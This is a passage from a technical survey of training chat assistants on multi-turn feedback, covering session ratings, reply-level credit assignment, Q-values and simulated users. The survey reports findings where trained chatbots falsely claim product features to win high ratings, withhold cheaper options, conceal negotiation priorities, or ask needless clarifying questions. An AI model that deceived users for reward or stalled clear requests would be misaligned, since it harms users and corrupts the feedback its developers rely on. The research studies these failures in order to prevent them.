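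There are also reasons to trust the rating. In many sessions the last reply matters most because it contains the result, as when a long debugging session finally produces a program that runs. A user may also care about the memory of a session. Someone who talks through a frightening diagnosis spends an hour in the conversation and perhaps years remembering it. *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule* (2025) examines the ethics of a version of this problem in medicine, where a doctor could prolong a procedure to leave the patient with a better memory of it. A user's utility also need not be a sum. Someone who values a session that builds to a good ending may prefer the one worth 19 to the one worth 26 without making a mistake.

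A user who has forgotten the good replies can give a session the same low rating as a user who cares most about endings, so collecting more ratings won't distinguish the two. A developer could instead ask a sample of users to score replies as they go, then show them those scores and let them revise the session rating. Users who change the low rating had misremembered the session, while those who keep it have a preference about the session as a whole.

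### Recovery, relapse and other effects of order

Evidence suggests that order also matters in conversations with an assistant. In *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs*, Gooding and Grefenstette (2025) studied about 2,100 conversations, averaging 8.7 turns, that crowdworkers had rated for satisfaction on a five-point scale. They converted each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that places messages with similar meanings close together. From the distances between messages and the time between turns, they computed measures such as how far replies strayed from what the user had asked and whether this distance grew during the conversation. They call the resulting signal TRACE.

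In one analysis, users were least satisfied when a relevant first reply was followed by a conversation that jumped about, a pattern labeled a "Broken Promise". They were most satisfied when a poor first reply was followed by a steady conversation. If users simply added up fixed scores for replies, the order of good and bad replies would not affect their satisfaction. In another analysis, satisfaction fell most when users kept to a consistent line of questions while the replies became less relevant. Casual chats showed signs of a peak effect, in which one very fitting reply could raise satisfaction with a conversation that otherwise wandered.

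Duration neglect fits these data less well. Each additional turn was associated with a rating about 0.08 points lower, although this may be because people keep going when the assistant hasn't solved their problem. The patterns involving two measures also call for some caution, because the researchers picked the four strongest from many candidate pairs. The fitted effect of the strongest pair spans 12 points, though the rating scale only runs from 1 to 5, so the model must be extrapolating to combinations that hardly occur. The direction of that effect is therefore more believable than its size.

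TRACE predicted ratings about as well as a language model that read the full transcript. Given two conversations with different ratings, TRACE picked the higher-rated one 68.2% of the time, compared with 70.0% for the language model and 80.2% for a combination of the two. Gooding and Grefenstette also cite a study of ChatGPT use in which automatic classifiers agreed only marginally with users' satisfaction ratings. A judge model that reads transcripts is therefore a weak substitute for asking users for a rating.

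### Fitting reply scores to the session score

Even a perfect session rating leaves the problem of credit assignment. Return decomposition tackles it by training a reward model to score replies so that the scores add up to the session's rating. Writing $R(c)$ for the rating of conversation $c$, training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(R(c) - \sum_t r_\theta(h_t,y_t)\Big)^2\Big]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the reward model's adjustable parameters.

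A session's rating can be divided among its replies because replies turn up in different combinations. If sessions containing replies A and B score 7, those with A and C score 5, and those with B and C score 6, then A must be worth 3, B 4 and C 2. If A and B only ever occurred together, we could work out their sum but not how to split it. In real conversations, no long reply occurs twice with the same history, so the reward model has to identify similar replies and score them alike.

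When one reply prepares for another, several ways of dividing the session's rating can fit equally well. Suppose the assistant asks a user for an error message and then fixes the bug, and the session scores 6. The reward model could give the question 0 and the fix 6, or 6 and 0, or 3 and 3. The choice would not matter with a training method that adds up later rewards. But if the developer trains on each reply separately, and the question scores 0, training favors any direct answer with a higher score, and the assistant stops asking for the information it needs.

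The simplest method gives every reply in a session an equal share of the rating. RUDDER, a method from 2019, predicts the final score after each step and credits the step with the change in the prediction. Take the session 8, 8, 8, 2 with the peak–end ratings above, and suppose each prediction assumes that the conversation stops there. The predicted score would be 8 after each of the first three replies and 5 after the fourth. The replies would get 8, 0, 0 and −3, so the last one would count as harmful although it scored 2. These credits add up to the session's rating of 5, but they also carry over the rating's bias.

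In *Improving Dialogue Agents by Decomposing One Global Explicit Annotation*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2024) supplemented the session rating with listeners' facial expressions. They used 1,656 video calls between people, averaging about half an hour, after which each participant reported how positive or negative they had felt overall. Their method, GELI, fits scores for individual utterances to this overall rating. It also pulls an utterance's score towards 1 if the listener's face looked pleased and towards 0 if it did not. The faces are used only in training, so the finished reward model needs only text as input.

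Using session ratings alone, the decomposition scored utterances that pleased the listener only 0.007 higher than the rest. Its squared error was 172, compared with 245 for always guessing the average rating, which leaves 70% of the variation unexplained. Adding the facial cue raised the difference between utterances to 0.063 but left the overall fit nearly the same, with a squared error of 177.

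The researchers then trained Llama 2, a language model from Meta, with each reward model. Crowdworkers read the conversation so far and the candidate next replies, then marked which replies met each of eight criteria. The table gives the percentage of cases for three of the criteria.

| Reward used in training | Would use again | Interesting | Sensible |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 28.0 | 24.3 | 80.3 |
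| Divided session rating | 11.3 | 18.0 | 69.0 |
| Facial cue | 26.0 | 19.3 | 90.0 |
| Both (GELI) | 41.7 | 38.0 | 80.7 |

Training on the divided rating alone made the model worse than the starting model on all eight criteria, while GELI was the best of the trained models on six. Lee and colleagues trained each model only once, so some of the difference could be luck. The experiment shows that local cues make a session rating more usable, but it doesn't test whether the assistant's sessions got better, because crowdworkers judged single replies and the training scored each reply without counting what came after it.

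A follow-up, *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025), uses a language model to divide the rating. OpenAI's o3-mini receives the transcript and the final score, with instructions to split the score among one speaker's utterances so that the parts sum to the total. A second version also includes written descriptions of the listener's pitch, gaze and facial expression. In one example, a speaker asks whether the other has finished college. From the text alone, the question looks like friendly interest, and the text-only version scored it as neutral or slightly positive. The version with the listener's reactions scored it as clearly negative.

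On the same video calls, one or other of the new versions came first on six of nine criteria. GELI stayed slightly ahead on the other three, including whether people would use the model again (23.3% against 21.3%). Most of these gaps are small compared with the variation between test samples. The paper also reports a much lower squared error, about 24, but the language model had the total before dividing it, and scores that add up to the right total can still credit the wrong replies. The researchers warn that small changes to the prompt's wording can change the scores considerably.

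### Predicting the outcome from each reply

A developer can avoid dividing the rating by estimating each reply's Q-value, which is how well sessions usually turn out after a reply like it. In *Iterative Policy Optimization*, Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2025) deploy the assistant, log complete conversations with their outcomes, and train a model to predict the discounted reward that followed each reply, given the reply and the conversation before it. Every reply in a session gets the session's outcome as its target. Any one target is very noisy, but the model learns the average over many sessions.

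The developer then uses this model as the reward model in ordinary single-turn training. Jiang and colleagues use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which generates several replies to the same history and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. The training program doesn't have to continue the conversation, because the prediction already includes what usually follows. Jiang and colleagues call the whole cycle IterPO. *Aligning LLMs Toward Multi-Turn Conversational Outcomes Using Iterative RLHF*, an earlier version of the work, tested the idea on conversations modelled on sales.

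Their main theorem assumes that the predictions are correct. It states that if the new assistant's replies have, on average, at least as high a Q-value as the old assistant's in every history, then the new assistant's expected return is at least as high from every opening. If the new assistant writes only the first reply and the old one writes the rest, the expected return is no lower than before, by assumption. Having the new assistant write the second reply as well doesn't lower it either, and the same holds for each further reply until the new assistant writes them all. Single-turn training therefore improves whole conversations when it uses a Q-value instead of a reward for one reply, which ignores the future.

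The outcome can be any function of the whole conversation, so the method also works when the user's utility is not a sum of reply scores. However, any flaw in the outcome also affects the method, including peak–end bias in a session rating.

The Q-values also depend on how the old assistant behaves later in the session. In the earlier example of the crashing program, guessing the cause was worth 4 and asking for the error message was worth 6. Suppose the old assistant ignores the message half the time, making the session worth 0. Asking then has a Q-value of 3, so the first round of training favours guessing. The same round teaches the assistant to use an error message when it has one, so asking could score close to 6 in the second round. But by then the assistant may hardly ever ask, and the new logs would contain too few cases to measure the improvement.

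Jiang and colleagues recognise that the logs of an assistant that nearly always replies in the same way contain little information about alternatives. They suggest varying its tone, length or use of emoji while collecting data. This would complicate the correction, because the logs would then come from an assistant different from the one in training.

The IterPO experiments used six negotiation games, with Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, playing both sides. Each of the four rounds produced 400 conversations. The table shows the average reward in new scenarios, discounted by a factor of 0.9 per turn.

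| Game | Starting model | Training on each turn alone | IterPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling on Craigslist | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Ultimatum game | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Deal or No Deal | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Camping supplies | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Job interview | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Project alliance | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.65 |

IterPO scored highest of the methods tested in every game except the one about camping supplies, where a method that learned only from whether the two sides reached an agreement scored 0.54. Looking ahead made almost no difference in the Craigslist game, where the sides bargain over a single price, and helped more in several games with more to trade. In two of these, the trained model concealed its own priorities more often and made more use of what its partner revealed. The reward was the quality of the model's own deal, so the results show that the method can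 optimize for a delayed outcome, but they don't show that the person on the other side benefits.

A Q-value is safe to use in this way only because GRPO compares replies that share the same history. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that any policy's advantage function can serve as a reward for each step of a longer sequence, while Q-values can lead to worse choices. Suppose a session is on course to be worth 6 and no reply changes that. Each reply then has a Q-value of 6, so the Q-values total 12 in a session of two replies and 60 in a session of ten, although the user gains 6 either way. The advantages total zero in both sessions because each one is zero.

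### Tracking a simulated user after every reply

A simulator can track how the user's condition changes after each reply, which a session rating does not show. Two projects from 2026 use this information to train models for emotional conversations.

*EIBench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes each simulated user with two numbers from 0 to 100, one for negative emotion and one for the relationship with the assistant. A language model plays the user and updates both numbers after every reply. The final score depends on how far the numbers have moved from their starting values towards a good or bad ending set in advance for that scenario. The scenarios include comforting someone, refusing a request under pressure, making up for a mistake and getting to know a stranger.

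For training, the assistant holds several conversations in the same scenario, and the final scores determine which conversations did better than average. The researchers then shift credit between the replies in each conversation. A reply's progress is half the fall in negative emotion plus half the improvement in the relationship, divided by 100. They subtract the conversation's average progress from each reply's progress and multiply the difference by 15.

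Suppose three replies make progress of 0.10, −0.05 and 0.04, and the conversation as a whole has an advantage of 0.5. The average progress is 0.03, so the corrections are 1.05, −1.2 and 0.15, which add up to zero. Adding them to 0.5 gives the replies advantages of 1.55, −0.7 and 0.65. Training will make the second reply less likely even though it belongs to a better-than-average conversation.

This raised the score of Qwen3-8B from −22.4 to +22.4, on a scale where 0 means the user ended up as they began. Training on the final score without credit for single replies reached only −4.9. Skipping the subtraction of the average gave +10.0, probably because the progress then counts as an extra reward for the whole conversation and distorts the comparison of outcomes.

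The gains depend partly on the simulator. A larger trained model scored 28.7 with the simulator used in training, higher than any of the 15 existing models. With a different simulator, it scored 18.9, below several of them. People's preferences among the existing models mostly agreed with the simulators' rankings (rank correlations of 0.82 and 0.70), but the human comparisons did not include the trained models.

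Crediting immediate progress can also penalize a reply that upsets the user at first but helps later. *MICA* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines immediate and later progress. In its simulation, a judge model tracks three kinds of unmet need for empathy as coordinates, with the origin meaning that the user needs nothing more. A reply's reward is the reduction in distance to the origin. If the needs go from (3, 4, 0) to (0, 4, 0), the distance falls from 5 to 4 and the reward is 1. Over a session, these rewards add up to the total reduction in distance.

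Each reply's credit gives equal weight to two comparisons. The first is between the reply's immediate reward and those of all other replies in the sampled conversations. The second is between its return, which is the discounted sum of rewards from that turn onwards, and the returns at the same turn in the other conversations. For example, a reply that moves the user 1 step further away but allows a gain of 3 at the next turn has an immediate reward of −1. With the paper's discount factor of 0.95, its return is −1 + 0.95 × 3 = 1.85.

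The second comparison isn't quite fair, because by the fifth turn the conversations have different histories, and a reply may have a high return only because its conversation was already going well. Zhang and colleagues accept this because comparing replies to the same history would require many branching conversations. Their results on EMPA, the benchmark from which they built the training simulation, suggest the compromise works.

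| Model | Before training | GRPO on the session total | MICA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.7 | 28.2 | 58.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.3 | 33.7 | 41.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 53.5 | 56.8 | 68.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 68.9 | 73.6 | 84.2 |

Both methods used the same feedback on each reply, but GRPO first added it up into one total. The difference between the last two columns therefore measures fairly directly how much training loses when it uses only a session score. The differences were much smaller on two tests of emotional understanding outside these long conversations. The researchers call the need for feedback after every turn a key limitation, since real users rarely provide it.

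### How many sessions a rating costs

Part of the loss is statistical. Suppose a session has ten replies whose values to the user vary independently, each with a variance of 1. A developer wants to know whether one version of a reply is better than another by 0.5. With $n$ sessions for each version, the difference between the two averages has a variance of $2\sigma^2/n$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of whatever the developer measures. For a true difference of 0.5 to equal two standard errors, $n$ must be $32\sigma^2$.

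If the developer can score the reply alone, $\sigma^2$ is 1 and they need 32 sessions for each version. If the developer sees only the session's total, variation in the other nine replies raises $\sigma^2$ to 10, and they need 320 sessions. Positive correlation between the replies, such as when a user in a good mood likes everything, increases the variance further. With a correlation of 0.2 between every two replies, the total has a variance of $10 + 90 \times 0.2 = 28$.

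The session rating looks better when the comparison is by number of judgements, because scoring all ten replies in 32 sessions also takes 320 judgements. If the developer varies all ten replies independently, the same 320 rated sessions provide information about each one. A user who has just had the conversation can also rate it in seconds.

Subtracting a prediction of the total based on the history so far reduces the noise further. In the independent case, a perfect prediction removes everything the earlier replies contributed. The credit for the seventh reply then varies only with that reply and the three after it, so its variance is 4 instead of 10. The average variance over all ten replies is 5.5. The credit for the first reply still has a variance of 10, which is a problem when the opening decides where the conversation goes.

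Jia and colleagues show that under some conditions the extra cost cannot grow out of control as sessions get longer. They analyse return decomposition itself, where the learner sees only totals and fits a reward for each step. If it then uses those rewards to estimate the value of a new policy, with probability $1-\delta$ the error is at most a constant times

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

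Here $H$ is the number of steps, $n$ the number of recorded sessions, $|\mathcal{R}|$ the number of reward functions the learner considers, and $C$ a measure of coverage. For a given error, the number of sessions in this bound grows with the cube of $H$. This growth is steep but polynomial, whereas many researchers had expected it to be exponential. The theorem is compatible with ten replies requiring ten times as much data as one.

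Coverage means that the recorded data contain enough of what the new policy will do. For each situation and action, the new policy's frequency is divided by the old policy's, and $C$ is the largest of these ratios. For example, suppose an assistant takes users through a ten-question form, where each question is the same whatever happened earlier. The old assistant uses plain wording half the time on each question, and the new one always does. Plain wording on any given question appears in half the recorded sessions, so $C$ is 2. Plain wording throughout appears in only one session in 1,024, so the ratio for whole sessions is 1,024. The theorem depends on $C$, whereas earlier analyses of session-level feedback depended on the whole-session ratio.

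Open conversation loses most of this advantage if the situation includes the entire history, as it has throughout the discussion of replies and values. The last history and the last reply together make up the whole conversation, so they also appear only once in 1,024 sessions, and $C$ is 1,024 instead of 2. To reduce $C$, the developer needs to describe the situation with a summary that many different conversations can share, such as the two numbers in EIBench. That summary must contain everything that affects what later replies are worth. Scores for mood and the relationship do not record, for example, whether the assistant has already told a joke, which affects the value of telling it again.

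The theorem also assumes that the rating is the sum of a reward for each step and that the true reward function is among those the learner considers. With a peak–end rating, a reply worth 2 lowers the rating after three excellent replies and raises it after three harmful ones. A reward model given only the summary must score the reply the same in both cases, unless the summary records the best and worst moments so far.

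## Judging a reply by a simulated continuation

A judge who compares two replies has to guess where each one would lead. A developer can keep this simple comparison and remove some of the guesswork by simulating how the conversation would continue after each reply. For each reply, a user simulator responds, the assistant answers, and they continue for one or more turns. The reply that led to the better result is labelled as preferred, and training proceeds with DPO or PPO as for any other pair.

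If $R(c)$ is the score of a conversation $c$, and $c_1, \dots, c_n$ are simulated conversations that all begin with history $h$ and reply $y$, the label rests on an estimate of the reply's Q-value:

$$\hat{Q}(h,y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R(c_i)$$

REFUEL, the method from Gao and colleagues, uses the same idea when it simulates the rest of the conversation after each of two replies. The weakness is that a language model writes all the user's messages after the reply.

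Researchers have simulated continuations of different lengths. The shortest adds one exchange, a longer one adds a few turns, and the longest includes what the user does with the advice after the conversation ends.

### Labelling a question by the answer it leads to

Someone who asks an assistant about football may mean the American game or soccer, but most assistants pick one and answer. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspect that per-reply labels cause this, because a labeller who sees only the next message may prefer a complete answer based on a guess to a clarifying question.

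They propose double-turn preferences instead. Several people who understand the same query in different ways each respond to the clarifying question, see the assistant's final answer, and check whether it is the one they wanted. The question's score is the share of people who end up satisfied:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i]$$

Here $y_i$ is the answer that person $i$ expects and $\hat{y}_i$ is the one they get. The formula for a direct answer is the same, except that everyone gets the same $\hat{y}$. If a question and a direct answer tie, the direct answer gets the label.

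If two people mean different sports, a direct answer can satisfy only one and scores at most 0.5, while a good question can satisfy both and score 1. If both people mean soccer and the direct answer is right, the scores are equal and the tie rule favours answering. The rule also favours answering if the assistant asks a sensible question but then gets one of the two final answers wrong. Unlike labels based on the optimal advantage, these labels don't reward a question whose answer the assistant can't use, because a real model has to write the final answer.

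In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, language models simulated the users who answered clarifying questions. The experiments used NQ-Open, a set of Google search queries that up to five annotators had answered, and AmbigQA, which adds answers for other readings of the queries. Each distinct answer to a query represented one user. A language model given that answer wrote the user's response to the clarifying question during training, and GPT-4 did so in the tests. The test set had 1,960 queries, of which 1,172 were ambiguous.

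The researchers first used examples to teach three small models to ask questions. They then applied DPO to pairs of candidate questions, ranked in different ways. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of expected answers a model found with the share of its answers that were right.

| Training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers only | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
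| Asking, learned from examples | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Asking, ranked by a single-reply reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Asking, ranked by the answers that followed | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Double-turn labels beat the single-reply reward model by 4.4 to 5.6 points. The extra turn may not explain the whole gap, because the double-turn labels also used the correct answers and came from the same kind of factual query as the test. The reward model was Starling, an existing model trained on 3.8 million comparisons of replies from many language models, and it had no access to the correct answers. A fairer comparison would have given single-reply judges the same queries and correct answers.

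The simulated users also had an unrealistic advantage because they knew the answer, which a person looking up a fact usually doesn't. The researchers threw out responses that contained the answer itself, but the remaining ones could still have hinted at it. On queries with only one accepted answer, Llama 2's score rose from 25.4 with direct answers to 38.3 with double-turn training. Zhang and colleagues conclude that clarifying questions can help a model find the right answer even when the query is clear, but hints from the simulated users could also explain some of the gain.

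They also trained models to choose between asking and answering. These models asked roughly 56% to 61% of the time and scored between 24.3 and 29.1, lower than the models that always asked. The Llama 2 model scored 24.3, compared with 23.4 when it asked about the same share of queries at random, so it had learned only a little about when a question is worth the user's time.

### Looking a few turns further

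A single follow-up is enough for a factual query, but not for writing an article or debugging a program. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *COLLABLLM*, used a longer horizon for these tasks. They score each reply with a multiturn-aware reward, which is the expected score of the conversation that follows from it:

$$\mathrm{MR}(h,y) = \mathbb{E}\big[R^*(c \mid g) \;\big|\; h, y\big]$$

$$R^*(c \mid g) \approx S(c,g) - \min\big[\lambda\, n(c),\, 1\big] + J(c)$$

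The user's goal is $g$. The task term $S$ compares the solution at the end of the conversation with a reference, using overlap with a target article for documents, tests for code, and answer checking for maths. The length term penalizes the $n(c)$ tokens that the user has to read and write. The judge term $J$ is a language model's rating, from 0 to 1, of qualities such as how engaging the conversation was.

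For code and maths, Wu and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.0005. The penalty is therefore 0.5 for a conversation of 1,000 tokens and 1, the maximum, for any conversation of 2,000 tokens or more.

Simulating every conversation to its end would take a lot of computation, so the method simulates at most two turns ahead and averages three continuations. This still takes up to six simulated exchanges per candidate reply, and an average of three is very noisy. In the earlier example of two tutoring openings, comparing one conversation from each identifies the better opening 55% of the time. Averaging three conversations for each raises this to about 59%, and averaging twenty raises it to about 74%.

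In one of the paper's examples, a simulated user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. One reply immediately supplies code, assuming that the user wants lower-case text with common words removed. The other asks about such details. A judge that rated only the immediate reply for helpfulness preferred the code. Both replies scored zero on the task alone, because the code was wrong and the question contained no code. With two or three turns of look-ahead, the question scored much higher, because the user's response led to a correct program.

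For training, GPT-4o-mini simulated users who had a goal but expressed it vaguely at first, and Llama-3.1-8B was the assistant. The table compares the version of Llama trained by DPO on its own conversations against two models that had no such training.

| Test | Original model | Original model, prompted to ask questions | COLLABLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents: overlap with target | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
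| Code: tests passed (%) | 9.3 | 11.0 | 13.0 |
| Maths: correct answers (%) | 11.0 | 12.5 | 16.5 |
| Maths: tokens per conversation | 3,400 | 2,900 | 2,370 |
| Documents: interactivity (out of 100) | 46 | 62 | 92 |

The paper's headline 18.5% improvement in task performance is relative. In maths, the trained model gave 33 correct answers out of 200 and the prompted model gave 25, a difference of little more than one standard error. Interactivity increased much more, but the training reward included a judge's rating of interactivity.

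These comparisons don't show whether looking ahead is better than judging the immediate reply, because neither baseline had any preference training. The evidence comes from an ablation, an experiment that changes one part of a method at a time. On the document task, Wu and colleagues trained models with three immediate rewards: a helpfulness rating, the task score alone, and the full formula with no look-ahead. They compared these with look-ahead windows of one, two and three turns. Looking ahead gave better documents, shorter conversations and higher interactivity than the immediate rewards, and longer windows generally helped. The full formula with no look-ahead is the important control, because it differs from the look-ahead versions only in how far it looks ahead. However, the ablation covers only one task, and simulated users supplied both the training and test conversations.

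In a separate study with real users, Wu and colleagues asked 201 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of the three assistants. They report that COLLABLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6%. It also reduced the time people spent by 10.4% compared with the original model and by 15.6% compared with the prompted one. Everyone had to complete at least eight exchanges, so the time saved probably came more from quicker exchanges than from fewer of them. The study again lacks an assistant trained on immediate rewards, so it supports the training as a whole rather than the look-ahead in particular.

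Some participants complained that COLLABLLM asked them to repeat things they had already said. The model may also ask too often in other settings. On a reading test that labels questions as ambiguous or clear, a version trained on the coding task asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16% for the original model. But it also did not directly answer 28% of the clear ones, up from about 10%.

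### When the outcome comes after the conversation

Simulating a conversation to its end still leaves the rater to forecast any consequences that come later. A customer who has just chosen a television with a chatbot's help can rate the conversation, but they haven't seen the television yet. Their rating depends on what they expect, and much of that expectation came from the chatbot.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, call this the difference between foresight and hindsight. Let $s$ be the facts that the user can't yet see, such as what the television can do, and let $U(s)$ be the utility of acting on the advice. The two values are

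$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b}\big[U(s)\big], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}\big[U(s)\big]$$

where $b$ is the user's belief after the conversation and $P$ is the prediction of a world model, a model that simulates outcomes. An assistant can raise the first value by giving good advice or by making the user too optimistic. A false claim doesn't improve the outcomes under $P$, provided the developer keeps the claim out of the world model's input. It can make them worse, because the user may act on it.

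An assistant that can influence a rater's forecast is a more serious problem than a rater who predicts badly. The bound from Assmus and colleagues assumes that a rater's forecasting error stays below a fixed limit, but training such an assistant on ratings favours the replies that make people most overconfident.

The proposed remedy, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), shows judges a simulated outcome before asking for their preference. Liang and colleagues tested it mainly on shopping tasks, in which a customer needs a product with a particular feature and chooses between three options. The chatbot can see each option's price and eight features, but the customer has to ask about them. Llama-3.1-70B, a larger language model, played the customer, the judge and the world model. In the main version of the method, the judge learns only whether the purchased product meets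 the customer's requirement.

The researchers measured true utility separately from satisfaction. Buying nothing is worth 0, and buying a product without the required feature is worth −1. Buying a suitable product is worth the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. In one test, a customer wanted a television with 8K resolution. Sets costing $1,860 and $1,438 had it, and the product information for a $1,010 set didn't include the resolution. Buying the $1,438 set is worth 1, and the $1,860 set about 0.77. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback said the $1,010 set had 8K, and the customer bought it. The one trained with simulated outcomes recommended the $1,438 set.

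The table shows averages for chatbots based on Llama 2, with the satisfaction rating converted to a scale from −1 to 1.

| Training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, immediate feedback | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, simulated outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO, immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO, outcome simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

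With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell. A rating of 0.97 is about 4.9 out of 5. Only an unsuitable purchase has negative utility, so an average of −0.71 means at least 71% of these customers bought something without the feature they needed. More immediate feedback of the same kind would have made the problem harder to see, because nearly every customer was very satisfied. When the chatbot's smaller model simulated the outcomes instead, the predictions were less accurate but most of the benefit remained, which fits the theory. The same pattern appeared in restaurant recommendations and course advice.

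The human study is stronger evidence because people rated the service both before and after they learned the truth. Liang and colleagues recruited 200 people and assigned half to each of two chatbots based on Llama 3. Participants looked for a product, decided whether to buy it and rated the service. Buyers then found out whether it met their requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

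| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted buying | 64% | 23% |

Before they learned the outcome, people couldn't tell the helpful chatbot from the harmful one. Their ratings of the two differed by 0.05, which is well within sampling error. The purchases were imaginary and people learned the outcome within minutes, so the study differs from asking people after weeks of real use. But it does show that a rating given at the end of a conversation can fail to reflect a large loss.

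Liang and colleagues also checked their simulated judge against people. In each of ten scenarios, with 30 participants per scenario, the majority preferred the same shop as the language model. This is encouraging, but a true agreement rate of only 74% would still produce ten matches out of ten about one time in twenty.

Hindsight helps the judge only if it reveals the relevant facts. In another test, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. A $950 model and a $770 model both had them, but the chatbot mentioned only the $950 one. The customer bought it, and the simulated outcome confirmed that its racks were adjustable. The utility formula values this purchase at 0.81 instead of 1, but the judge never learned about the cheaper dishwasher. RLHS with this limited outcome can therefore discourage false claims without discouraging the chatbot from withholding information. The researchers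 also tried a version that reveals everything about the options, which is easy in a simulated shop but much harder elsewhere.

It also has to extend far enough. If the outcomes shown are accurate and stop after $N$ steps, the remaining error in comparing two options is at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards between 0 and 1, simulating ten steps leaves a possible error of about 3.1 out of a maximum total of 10, and simulating thirty steps leaves about 0.4. This bound leaves out any error in the predictions themselves. Predicting thirty steps of a person's life after they ask whether to leave their job is much harder than looking up a television's resolution in a product table. If a world model predicted a good outcome because the assistant's advice sounded confident, the original problem would return.

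### How closely simulated users resemble people

All of these methods depend on simulated people behaving like real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 451 people and 31 language models that played customers. Both groups brought the same 165 airline and shopping requests to the same AI agent.

The simulated customers were easier to deal with than people. They gave more information at the start, wrote more politely and complained less. 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people, but its success rate was higher with most general-purpose simulators, at up to 77.8%. With four models trained specifically to imitate users, it was lower than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to trouble following the task instructions, not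 to greater realism.

Differences between simulated and real users can bias the labels in either direction. A simulated user who volunteers every detail makes clarifying questions look unnecessary, while one who never loses patience hides the risk that a question will make users leave. Suppose a direct answer satisfies 60% of users, and a clarifying question leads to a satisfactory answer for 90% of those who respond to it. If the simulated user always responds, asking looks better. But if 40% of real users leave instead of responding, asking satisfies only 54%, and answering directly is better.

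Telling the simulator to behave more like a person may not be enough to make it realistic. When Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini instructions based on their findings, some of its behaviour became more realistic, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) describes a similar difficulty with ConvApparel, a Google project based on 4,146 conversations about buying clothes. The project's prompted simulator was told to quit if it became too annoyed, but a gap in realism remained.

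Language models also tend to rate conversations more generously than people do. In one study, GPT-5.1's overall scores were higher than people's by 18% of the scale. An automatic check doesn't necessarily match people's judgments either. Of the conversations that the benchmark's check marked as failures in the same study, people judged 70.6% successful. Both the judge term and the task term in a reward like COLLABLLM's could therefore differ from what users think.

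A more direct test is to train assistants with different simulators and see which assistant people prefer. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) did this with a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. One simulator was a language model instructed to play a user, and the other was the same language model fine-tuned on messages real people had sent to ChatGPT models. Everything else in the training was the same, and language models judged each complete conversation.

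The researchers then had 283 people write with two assistants side by side and choose the better reply at each turn. The assistant trained with the role-playing simulator won 50.6% of comparisons against the original model, no detectable improvement. The one trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1% against the original and 57.3% against the first assistant. In conversations with its own simulator, the first assistant's score had risen from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, so a developer who tested it only in simulation would have thought the training had worked.

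Suh and colleagues also trained an assistant without a simulator, on single replies to histories from real conversations. They then tested the assistants in conversations with a different fine-tuned simulator, which none of them had seen in training. The assistant trained without a simulator scored 80.9, compared with 82.8 for the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator and 76.8 for the best one trained with a role-playing simulator. Simulating later turns with an unrealistic user therefore produced a worse assistant than training without a simulator.

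This seems to conflict with Wu and colleagues' COLLABLLM, which did well with real users after training with a role-playing simulator, but the projects differ in ways that could matter. Wu and colleagues simulated the conversation after individual replies and compared the results with reference solutions, while Suh and colleagues scored whole conversations without a reference. Wu and colleagues also used a larger assistant. A reference solution may prevent an unrealistic simulated user from misdirecting training, but neither study tests this.

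Building better simulators seems to depend more on data from people than on larger models. In a test on real requests, Suh and colleagues found that a larger role-playing simulator did not significantly improve the trained assistant, while a larger fine-tuned simulator raised the assistant's win rate against the original model from 68.4% to 75.0%. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) reports progress with UserLM-2.0, a small fine-tuned simulator that produces 100 valid conversations for $0.11, compared with $205.20 for GPT-5.6-Sol. Real conversations still had a 28.2% lead over it in naturalness and an 8.0% lead in coverage, one of the measures of whether a simulator stays on task.

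### The assistant that writes the rest

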